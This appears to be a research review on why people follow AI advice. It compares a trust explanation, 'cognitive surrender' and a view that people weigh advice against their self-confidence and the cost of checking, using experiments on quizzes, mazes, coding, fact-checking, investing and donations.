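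Money made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 2 they requested advice on 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 otherwise. In experiment 3 the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. With money at stake, accuracy among people with AI rose in all three experiments but stayed well below that of people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but found no significant sign of this.

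With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. The rates in experiment 4 imply that people who saw the AI's answers lost about 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 4 cents.

### Cognitive surrender

The film questions tested memory, where people often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning problems that people can solve alone with some effort. They propose that AI now acts as a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. They call adopting its output with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and contrast this with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking.

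The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants solved seven such problems and could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

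The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of whom had no access to AI. Participants with AI consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if that answer was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

| | Accuracy in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

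The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers, so some who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Suppose that people who had access to the AI but didn't consult it were right as often as the group without access, and that those who consulted it would otherwise have been right that often too. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% then means that wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers among those who consulted it by about 60%.

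Participants with access to AI were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. If people follow AI to save effort, they should follow it more when rushed. Participants consulted the AI on 50% of problems under time pressure and 54% without time pressure. When it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time under pressure and 75% without. An analysis pooling all three experiments did find more surrender under time pressure, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.044).

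In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%). In signal detection terms, their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was much higher than the control group's, at about 1.2 against 0.3, while their general reluctance to accept advice (c) was only slightly higher, at about −0.8 against −1.0. A simple drop in trust would mostly have raised c.

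Participants given money and feedback probably improved because they solved more of the problems themselves. Without AI, they answered 64% of problems correctly, compared with 42% in the control group. Wrong advice was no less damaging to them, since accuracy with access to a wrong AI was 19 points below the group's unaided level, compared with 12 points below it in the control group.

Trust did play a role. After the task, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more accurate when the AI was wrong, mainly because they consulted it less often.

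### The reply that following reveals trust

Shaw and Nave's correlations suggest that surrender and trust are largely compatible explanations. Someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions and seldom noticed an error may stop checking its answers. They then follow an answer without reflecting on it, but they do so because of their earlier experience with the system. Lee and See similarly describe trust as what people rely on when they cannot check everything.

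The correlations are weaker evidence for this reply because participants rated their trust after the task. Those who had relied on the AI may have said they trusted it as a way to make sense of what they had done. Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by comparing each rating with the decision that followed it.

Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender does not show how much thought participants gave to the AI's answer. They count a trial as surrender whenever a participant consults the AI and gives its wrong answer, which happened in 73% of trials with wrong advice. This would include a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, but not one who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation.

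The reply applies even more directly to the film experiments, which did not measure trust. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain their results, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Nobody had told them, and most people would expect an AI to correctly name the colour of a football kit in a famous film. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer should expect to gain 5 cents by giving it, so answering was reasonable given what participants believed. Marcoccia and colleagues also list trust as a possible mechanism, alongside a lower perceived cost of answering and fluent wording.

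The effect of money is harder to explain on the trust view. If participants really thought the AI was right three times in four, paying them for correct answers should have given them more reason to consult it, but they consulted it less. Perhaps they had doubts that they didn't act on until a mistake cost them money, or perhaps the money made them search their own memories first. The change was also small, at less than one question in six.

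### How far wrong advice overstates the harm

All these experiments needed an AI that made mistakes, to test whether people would accept them. The accuracy figures are therefore much too low as estimates for ordinary use. Even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without. Based on the same figures, access would help on average if the AI was right on more than about 36% of the problems. If it were right on 90% of them and people behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be about 67%. Skitka's students also did better overall with their flawed aid, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 without it.

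Marcoccia and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on their film questions. All of them failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often got the others right. The answer key may also have exaggerated the harm from the AI's advice. For the vehicle question, it accepted "a car", which could be a vague guess, but not the AI's specific suggestion, a Fiat 500.

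Even so, the behaviour is real. A person who copies whatever answer appears does well with a good AI but has no protection when it is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### Telling unreflective following from trust

Researchers could test this view by showing two groups the same suggested answer, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that a program picked it at random. If both groups stop saying "I don't know", trust in the AI cannot be the reason.

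Another approach is to ask people, before they decide, how likely the AI's answer is to be right and how likely their own is. Someone who follows the AI while rating their own answer as more likely is not acting on trust. But asking may change what people do. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, only 17% of unaided responses were "I don't know" or similar, about half the rate in their other experiments without stakes. They suspect that the ratings encouraged people to guess.

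Jones and colleagues came closer to a direct test by varying the AI's record. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five two-choice questions with a language model and learned the correct answer after each. The model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had been very unsure about, it always argued against the student's original answer.

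| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer | Rated reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The 34-point gap between the first and last rows supports the trust view, since students followed the model less after seeing it fail. But 61% still adopted the model's answer after it had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, because the students were so unsure of their original answers. Adoption therefore stayed about 20 points above chance despite the model's record.

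Unreflective following could explain that remainder, but so could good arguments. A rating of 2.5 is also above the bottom of the scale, so some students may have kept a little trust after only four failures. Repeating the experiment with bare hints, and recording whether students checked the answer when they had the chance, would help separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to compare people with equal trust, because people who trust a system have a reason to check it less.

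## The view that people weigh advice against their own confidence and the cost of checking

On this view, people follow advice when that seems better than the alternatives, and trust is only one of the things they consider. Two nurses can therefore trust a dosing program equally and still treat its advice differently. A nurse who has worked out this kind of dose hundreds of times keeps her own figure when the program gives a different one, while a nurse who is new to the ward accepts the program's figure. Even the experienced nurse might accept it if recalculating would take ten minutes and a small error would do no harm.

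### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to use an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to run the plant by hand otherwise. An operator who rates her trust in a pump controller at 6 out of 10 would use it if she rated her own skill at 4, but would control the pump by hand if she rated her skill at 8.

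*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports a time-series model that explained 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation. This supports the trust view less than it first appears to, because the model combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation. The result doesn't show how well trust alone would predict reliance.

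Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar pattern when people managed a warehouse or identified hostile ships. The further their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation. Perceived workload also mattered, as expected if people hand over work when they have most to gain. But subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that a 6 means the same thing on both scales. The difference could also predict use even if only one of the ratings mattered.

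### The best weight on advice

For numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate how much weight advice deserves. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a journey time. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so the size of one error is no clue to the other. The person's errors have a standard deviation of σ_p and the AI's have one of σ_a. If the person puts a weight of *w* on the AI's estimate and 1 − *w* on their own, the errors of the combined estimate have this variance:

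variance = (1 − w)²σ_p² + w²σ_a²

Increasing *w* shrinks the part that comes from the person's errors and enlarges the part that comes from the AI's. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σ_p² + 2wσ_a² = 0

best w = σ_p² ÷ (σ_p² + σ_a²)

If the standard deviations are 10 minutes for the person and 5 for the AI, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes, slightly lower than the AI's alone. The table shows the effect of other weights, with this AI and with one only as accurate as the person.

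| Weight on the AI's estimate | Typical error if the AI's is 10 minutes | Typical error if the AI's is 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

People rarely know these standard deviations, so they judge the AI's errors by how much they trust it and their own errors by how confident they are in themselves. A weight of 0.39 would be right for someone who thought the AI's typical error was 25% larger than their own. They might think so because they underrate the AI or overrate themselves, and the weight alone is not enough to tell which.

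The formula also suggests that people who never say "I don't know" when they can see an AI's answer may still be weighing that answer. Someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle was has, in effect, a very large σ_p, so they should give almost all the weight to the AI's answer.

If the person and the AI in the example tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the AI rises from 0.8 to 1, and the person's estimate adds nothing useful.

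### Why people give their own opinion too much weight

People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets on advice of all kinds, with 17,296 participants, and found that people moved 39% of the way on average. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

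Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than it deserves. Giving advice little weight is not always a mistake, since some advice is poor. The 48% is the clearest sign of discounting, because an adviser who is more accurate than the person deserves more than half the weight. That figure may be too high, since it fell to 41% when Bailey and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished.

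*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two possible reasons why people give advice too little weight. They may anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little. They also know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Bailey and colleagues discuss a third possibility, that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from an average adviser than to the benefit of good advice.

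Another possibility is that people think they are more accurate than their advisers. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged which way it was moving and said how likely they were to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Each participant worked in turn with seven advisers that differed in accuracy, average confidence and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

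In the first experiment, the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the best average weight for their advice was about 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36, even though after each set of trials they estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the adviser's at 56%. They also gave the best adviser less than half the weight, although they recognised that it was more accurate than they were.

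In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's before every set of trials. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 and were no closer overall to the best possible use of it.

Participants seem to have known how good an adviser was in general without using that knowledge to judge individual answers. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an expert usually knows better but too often treating the current case as an exception. Overconfidence probably contributed. Right after each answer in the first experiment, participants estimated their chance of being right at 69% on average, when it was 46%.

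Participants gave more weight to accurate advisers, and to any adviser that was more confident than they were on a particular trial. But they adjusted too little for accuracy and gave too much weight to advisers that were confident about everything.

As in the table above, discounting lowered accuracy the most when the advice was best. In the first experiment, final accuracy was 4 percentage points below the best achievable with an adviser that matched the participant in every respect. The gap was 12 points with the most accurate adviser, and participants would have done better by copying that adviser every time.

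### How conflicting advice affects confidence

Advice can also change how sure people are of their own answer. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and an AI that is right 60% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, the chance that the person is right falls to 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%. They should keep their answer but be less confident in it. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the chance would fall to 37% and they should switch.

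*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. It found that people were less confident in their decisions after seeing AI advice that conflicted with their own judgement. After a short conversation with another person, each of 440 participants predicted how much money that person had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and predicted again.

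Participants were less confident after receiving the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

This fits the weighing view, since people who rejected the advice still seem to have treated it as evidence. But every participant received advice, so their confidence might have fallen even without it when they answered a second time. The people who rejected it were also probably more confident at the start, which left their ratings more room to fall.

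### The cost of checking

People often have a third option besides following advice and keeping their own answer, which is to check. Suppose someone believes an AI is right with probability *q*, a mistake would cost them *L*, and a check that always reveals the right answer costs *k*. Checking is worthwhile compared with accepting the answer outright when

(1 − q)L > k

A pharmacist who is 99% sure of a program's answer should still check it if a mistake would cost £10,000 and checking costs £5, because the check prevents an average loss of £100. Someone who is only 80% sure of a restaurant's opening hours might reasonably not bother. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) similarly argues that checking need not be a sign of distrust. It also points out that users of many other decision aids can't check anything in time, while chatbot users can often look up a fact or ask for the reasoning.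 Novice programmers, for instance, can often test AI-written code just by running it.

Trust affects this choice through *q*, so a change in trust alters what someone does only if it moves *q* across the threshold. If a mistake would be 20 times as bad as having to check, people should check whenever *q* is below 95%. Raising their trust from 70% to 90% would then not change what they do.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects reliance on it, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation of the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot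 the mistake.

| What changed | Effect on accepting wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Larger maze, no explanation | More accepted in medium mazes than in small ones |
| Route highlighted on the maze | Fewer accepted in large mazes; no clear change in small or medium ones |
| Route written out as directions ("left, up, right") | More accepted than with the highlighted route; no better than no explanation |
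| Route turned blue after crossing a wall | None accepted, among 15 people |
| Reward per correct maze raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fewer accepted |

These results are hard to explain if people accept any available answer. The AI's suggestion was equally available in every version, but people accepted fewer wrong ones when mistakes were easy to see. The effect of the reward also fits the formula. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, someone who checked perfectly would earn an extra 0.2 cents per maze at the lower reward and 10 cents at the higher one. Two of Vasconcelos and colleagues' predictions failed. They had expected the highlighted route to help in medium mazes too, and its effect in large mazes to depend on how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

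Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to prevent differences in trust from affecting their results. They gave the AI no name or personality, called its answers "suggestions", didn't state its accuracy and gave no feedback during the main task. Random assignment should also have made initial trust similar across groups. But a highlighted route that runs through a wall reveals an error as clearly as feedback would, so people who could easily check the route may also have come to trust the AI less.

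Making checks quicker doesn't always reduce over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used a source document to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. Some also saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an explanation by a language model. Both aids sped up the judgements without making them less accurate overall. Compared with people who had the document alone, those shown passages accepted fewer of the AI's answers. Those shown explanations accepted more, trusted the AI more and missed errors. An explanation that recommends a verdict is itself advice, and people can follow it instead of checking.

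### When users check and developers respond

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how AI developers behave, and developers may behave differently if nobody checks. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this as a repeated game. A developer chooses whether to make a safe or an unsafe system. Users choose whether to use it and how often to spend resources checking the developer's conduct. Over time, both groups copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

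In the main simulations, each pair plays ten rounds. A user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The table applies the model's payoff formulas to a check that subtracts 0.1 from the user's payoff and to one that subtracts 1. Users who reduce their checking do so after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time.

| User's strategy | Cheap check: safe / unsafe developer | Expensive check: safe / unsafe developer |
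|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 / −0.80 | 4.00 / −0.80 |
| Never use | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Check every round, stop using if unsafe | 3.90 / −0.18 | 3.00 / −1.08 |
| Same, but ease off after safe rounds | 3.95 / −0.18 | 3.53 / −1.08 |
| Same, but ease off after unsafe rounds | 3.90 / −0.13 | 3.00 / −0.56 |

When checking takes little effort, users lose little by doing it if the developer is safe and avoid most of the loss if it isn't. When checking takes a lot of effort, a user who checks every round does worse than one who never checks, whether or not the developer is safe.

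Developers earn 4 per round of use, and safety costs them 0.5. If the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1, a developer whose users never check earns 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. If users check every round, they abandon an unsafe system after the first round, and its developer averages 0.39. Each user is best off not checking a safe developer, but if all users stop checking, developers have a reason to become unsafe.

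In simulations with this small fine, developers kept building safe systems when the checking cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers then built unsafe systems, and users finally abandoned the technology. With larger fines, safe and widely used systems could last even if users rarely checked.

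The model shows how incentives could produce these patterns, but it contains no data on real users. It also cannot test whether trust causes following, because Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often. A user who stops checking because it is too burdensome counts as trusting, even if they think the system is probably unsafe.

### Weighing with wrong beliefs

Weighing advice carefully leads to bad decisions if the beliefs behind it are wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from AIs of varying quality. When they had a poor AI and didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was.

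People may also misjudge when help is worth having. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) asked participants to estimate how much of a news article an AI had written. Participants offered more for help from an AI detector than for help from other people, although the detector was no more useful. They didn't offer more when the articles were harder to judge.

Accurate information about the adviser restored performance in the lie-detection experiment but helped Zonca and colleagues' participants only a little. One possible reason is that people can simply ignore a poor adviser, whereas using a good but imperfect one well also requires knowing which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. Participants whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy did come closer to the best possible use of advice, even after Zonca and colleagues allowed for participants' accuracy without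 advice.

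## Does stated trust predict who follows?

The three views differ most clearly on how well a trust rating should predict who follows AI instructions. On the trust view, it should predict this well, and on the ready-answer view, it should hardly matter. On the weighing view, it should have some predictive value, but less when checking is easy or when people differ widely in self-confidence.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and, from their behaviour, their dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. This counts against the simplest version of the trust view.

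Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised dependence. For example, if a better system raised average trust by 20 points out of 100, dependence might rise by only 10 percentage points. Trust could still be the only cause of dependence, but with a weakened effect. The weighing view offers a reason for the weaker effect, since a better system doesn't make its users less busy or less confident in themselves. The exact ratio depends on how researchers put ratings and behaviour on a common scale.

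### Correlations between averages and between decisions

The very high correlations that Srinivasan and Thomason found were between averages for each level of trust, so they need not contradict the low ones. To see how the correlation depends on the number of decisions behind each average, suppose some nurses disagree with a dosing program 30 times and rate their trust in it before each decision.

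| Trust before the decision | Followed the program | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

The rates of following the AI's instructions are 40%, 50% and 60%, which correlate perfectly with trust. But across the 30 separate decisions, the correlation is only 0.16. Someone who knew every trust rating could guess 17 of the 30 decisions correctly, compared with 15 by tossing a coin.

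Most studies compare people, which falls somewhere between these extremes. A large group of nurses might have a third at each level of trust and follow the program at the rates above. The correlation between a nurse's trust and her own following rate would then be about 0.16 if each made one decision, 0.42 if each made eight and 0.86 if each made a hundred. Trust has the same effect on behaviour in all three cases, but the correlation rises because more decisions average out more of the chance variation.

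A correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how much trust matters. The difference in following rates is more informative, and here it is 20 percentage points between trust ratings of 3 and 9. That is large enough to matter to a hospital but too small to predict whether a particular nurse will follow the next instruction.

### Changes in one person and differences between people

The table also doesn't show who made each decision. The rows could describe one nurse whose trust rose over three months, or three nurses whose trust never changed. The relationship between trust and following instructions can differ within one person and across people. One can even be positive while the other is negative, as in another invented example.

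| Nurse | At her lower trust | At her higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| New to the ward | Trust 3, follows 60% | Trust 5, follows 80% |
| Experienced | Trust 7, follows 20% | Trust 9, follows 40% |

Each nurse follows the program more often when her own trust in it rises. But the experienced nurse trusts it more than the new nurse and follows it less often, perhaps because she is surer of her own figures. Across the four rates at which the nurses follow the program, the correlation with trust is −0.6. A researcher who ignored which nurse each rate came from would conclude that trust makes people follow the program less.

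Conversely, trusting people might follow AI advice more often than sceptics do, even if no one's behaviour changes when their own trust changes. Raising someone's trust would then not change whether they follow advice, but a trust questionnaire could still identify people who are likely to follow wrong advice.

Patton and Wickens's low average is a correlation across people, so the link within each person could be stronger. People also use rating scales differently, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. This makes comparisons between people less reliable, but it matters less when researchers compare one person's ratings with each other. Even within one person, trust may not be the cause, because a run of difficult cases could make a nurse both readier to accept help and more grateful for it.

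### Programmers who could test the code

Gardella and colleagues tested each step in the cycle of trust, following and performance. Their 27 novice programmers used Copilot in two 20-minute blocks, with up to eight short Python tasks in each. Participants could move to the next task only when their code passed tests, and the top two scorers at each of two universities won a bonus. The researchers compared participants' trust before each block with the number of times they accepted Copilot's code during it.

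| Step in the cycle | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust before the block → code accepted | 1% fewer acceptances per point of trust (not significant) |
| Code accepted → tasks completed | 2% more tasks per acceptance |
| Tasks completed → trust afterwards | 0.17 more points of trust per task |

Prior trust did not predict how much code people accepted, but with only 27 participants the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% fewer acceptances for each additional point of trust to 8% more. A programmer who rated their trust at 8 might therefore accept anywhere from a third less code to nearly 40% more than one who rated it at 4.

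The other two steps fit the cycle better. Participants accepted code about 19 times per block on average, and someone who accepted it 14 more times than another participant would complete about a third more tasks. But programmers who complete more tasks also see more suggestions, so completing more tasks may account for some of the extra acceptances. Trust fell after a block unless the participant had completed about three tasks, and the median was two tasks.

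Students at the second university trusted Copilot about 1.2 points more than those at the first but accepted code 58% less often. They also had a newer version with a chat panel, so the tool may explain the difference. The count of accepted suggestions left out any that participants copied or typed by hand, and this might have affected the results for one version more than the other.

Gardella and colleagues think trust mattered little because accepting code carried so little risk. Participants could run the tests and undo anything that failed, so even a sceptic had reason to try a suggestion. This is what the weighing view predicts when checking is easy. The result is therefore less applicable to advice that people can't easily test, such as a medical diagnosis given to a patient. The Copilot versions dated from 2023 and 2024, so the estimated benefit of accepting code may not hold for current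 tools.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a similar gap among 17 military aviators who handled several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their trust in the automation nor their general tendency to trust technology predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept prompts to use automation when their workload was higher, and more likely to turn it on unprompted for tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking a target. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust, though the study did detect an effect of workload.

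### Fact-checkers and an impossible set of correlations

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a clearer link between trust and following the AI. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict and stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict before choosing to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdicts, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither.

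In a study by Warren and colleagues, people used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Across all participants, trust correlated positively with using the AI's verdicts (0.425). But within each group, trust correlated negatively with agreement with the AI (−0.35 with uncertainty explanations, −0.17 with verdict explanations and −0.35 with no explanation).

A pooled correlation can differ in sign from the correlation in every group, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It arises when the groups differ a lot on both measures. If one type of explanation had made people both trust the AI much more and use its verdicts much more, the pooled data could slope upwards even though trusting people in each group used fewer verdicts. The formula is:

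pooled correlation = w√((1 − A)(1 − B)) + b√(AB)

Here *w* is the correlation within groups and *b* is the correlation between the groups' averages. *A* is the share of the variation in trust that comes from differences between groups, and *B* is the corresponding share for use of the AI's verdicts.

The groups used 52%, 58% and 54% of the verdicts, and the reported test of this difference implies that *B* is about 1.7%. Neither *b* nor *A* can exceed 1, so the second term is at most √0.017, or about 0.13. The first term can't be positive if the correlation is negative in every group. The pooled correlation therefore can't exceed 0.13, and the published figures can't all be right.

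The most likely explanation is a labelling error. The three negative correlations average −0.29, the same correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and using the evidence documents. If the three figures describe use of evidence, they do not contradict the 0.425 figure.

On that reading, trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI's verdicts. This supports the trust view more than the programming and aviation results do. But participants rated their trust after the task, and the scale covered their intentions as well as their beliefs. Someone who had read the documents and agreed with most of the verdicts would have had good reason to use them and to trust the AI. Without a first answer from each participant, nobody can tell that person from one who deferred to the AI.

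People who trusted the AI more used the documents less and the AI's explanations slightly more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Trust may therefore influence whether people check an answer, and what they find may then determine whether they follow it, which would fit the weighing view.

### Investors who preferred human advice

People can also prefer one adviser and still be influenced just as much by another. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. More than 1,250 people made investment decisions with real money at stake. Most said beforehand that they would rather get advice from a human than from an AI.

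In experiments by Musso and Kappes, participants chose how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. They moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards a human's. In the one experiment that also examined trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

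Musso and Kappes suggest that people often dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how good a particular recommendation is. Someone might resent AI's effect on jobs and still be convinced by its argument for a bond fund. The ready-answer view could also explain the result. The experiments did not test whether the recommendations were good, so they can't show whether people were wise to listen.

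The contrast between preference and behaviour is less surprising if the preference is weak. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments of the same kind, with 138 and 578 participants. In the first, the average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. But people with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred.

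In the second experiment, people's stated intention to take an adviser's advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. This fits Lee and See's sequence, in which intentions come just before behaviour. Preferences are also comparisons, so a person who rates a human adviser at 8 and an AI at 7 prefers the human but has reason to listen to both.

Random assignment may also have removed an important effect of trust, because in ordinary life a sceptic might never ask an AI for investment advice. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, notes that aversion to AI and a lack of trust in its recommendations could seriously hinder its spread in financial advice. Trust may affect who asks an AI for advice more than it affects who follows that advice.

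### A more trusted adviser and the same donations

Participants in the investment experiments preferred humans, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference and another gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

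| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the participant's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The difference in trustworthiness was large (0.92 standard deviations), but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimates rule out a big increase, since compared with human advice, AI advice could plausibly have raised the average donation by at most about £3 or lowered it by as much as about £8.

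This is weaker evidence against the trust view than it may seem, because trust can change someone's decision only if the advice differs from what they already planned to do. The AI affirmed most people's actions, and someone who already planned to donate £25 and hears that it is a sensible amount will probably give £25 whether or not they trust the adviser. When the AI and human advisers did name an amount, they also suggested almost the same one.

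The model seems to have adapted its advice to each participant. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested giving little more than a third of that on average. Participants also mostly kept to their own plans. Among those with an adviser, the amount they first intended to give accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

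Some participants may have followed the advice even though the averages were equal, since one person may have given more after the conversation and another less. Participants who rated their adviser as more trustworthy also reported that the advice had changed their minds more, with a correlation of 0.42 for human advisers and 0.17 for the AI. But they gave both ratings after the conversation, and people who enjoyed it may have given higher ratings on both.

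The ratings also depended partly on whether participants believed what the researchers had told them. Only 64% of those with a human adviser thought they had talked to a human. Maier and colleagues compared the AI group with only these believers and still found no difference in donations.

An AI that tries to raise money can change what people give. In an experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. People who talked to the AI gave about 15p more. The AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment wasn't trying to raise money, so its failure to change donations may have more to do with what it advised than with how much people trusted it.

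### How self-confidence can hide the effect of trust

A low correlation between trust and following is also what the weighing view predicts if people compare their trust in an AI with their confidence in themselves. Suppose the tendency to follow depends only on trust minus self-confidence, and both ratings vary equally between people. If ρ is the correlation between the two ratings, the correlation between trust and the tendency to follow is:

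√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

| Correlation between trust and self-confidence | Correlation between trust and the tendency to follow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
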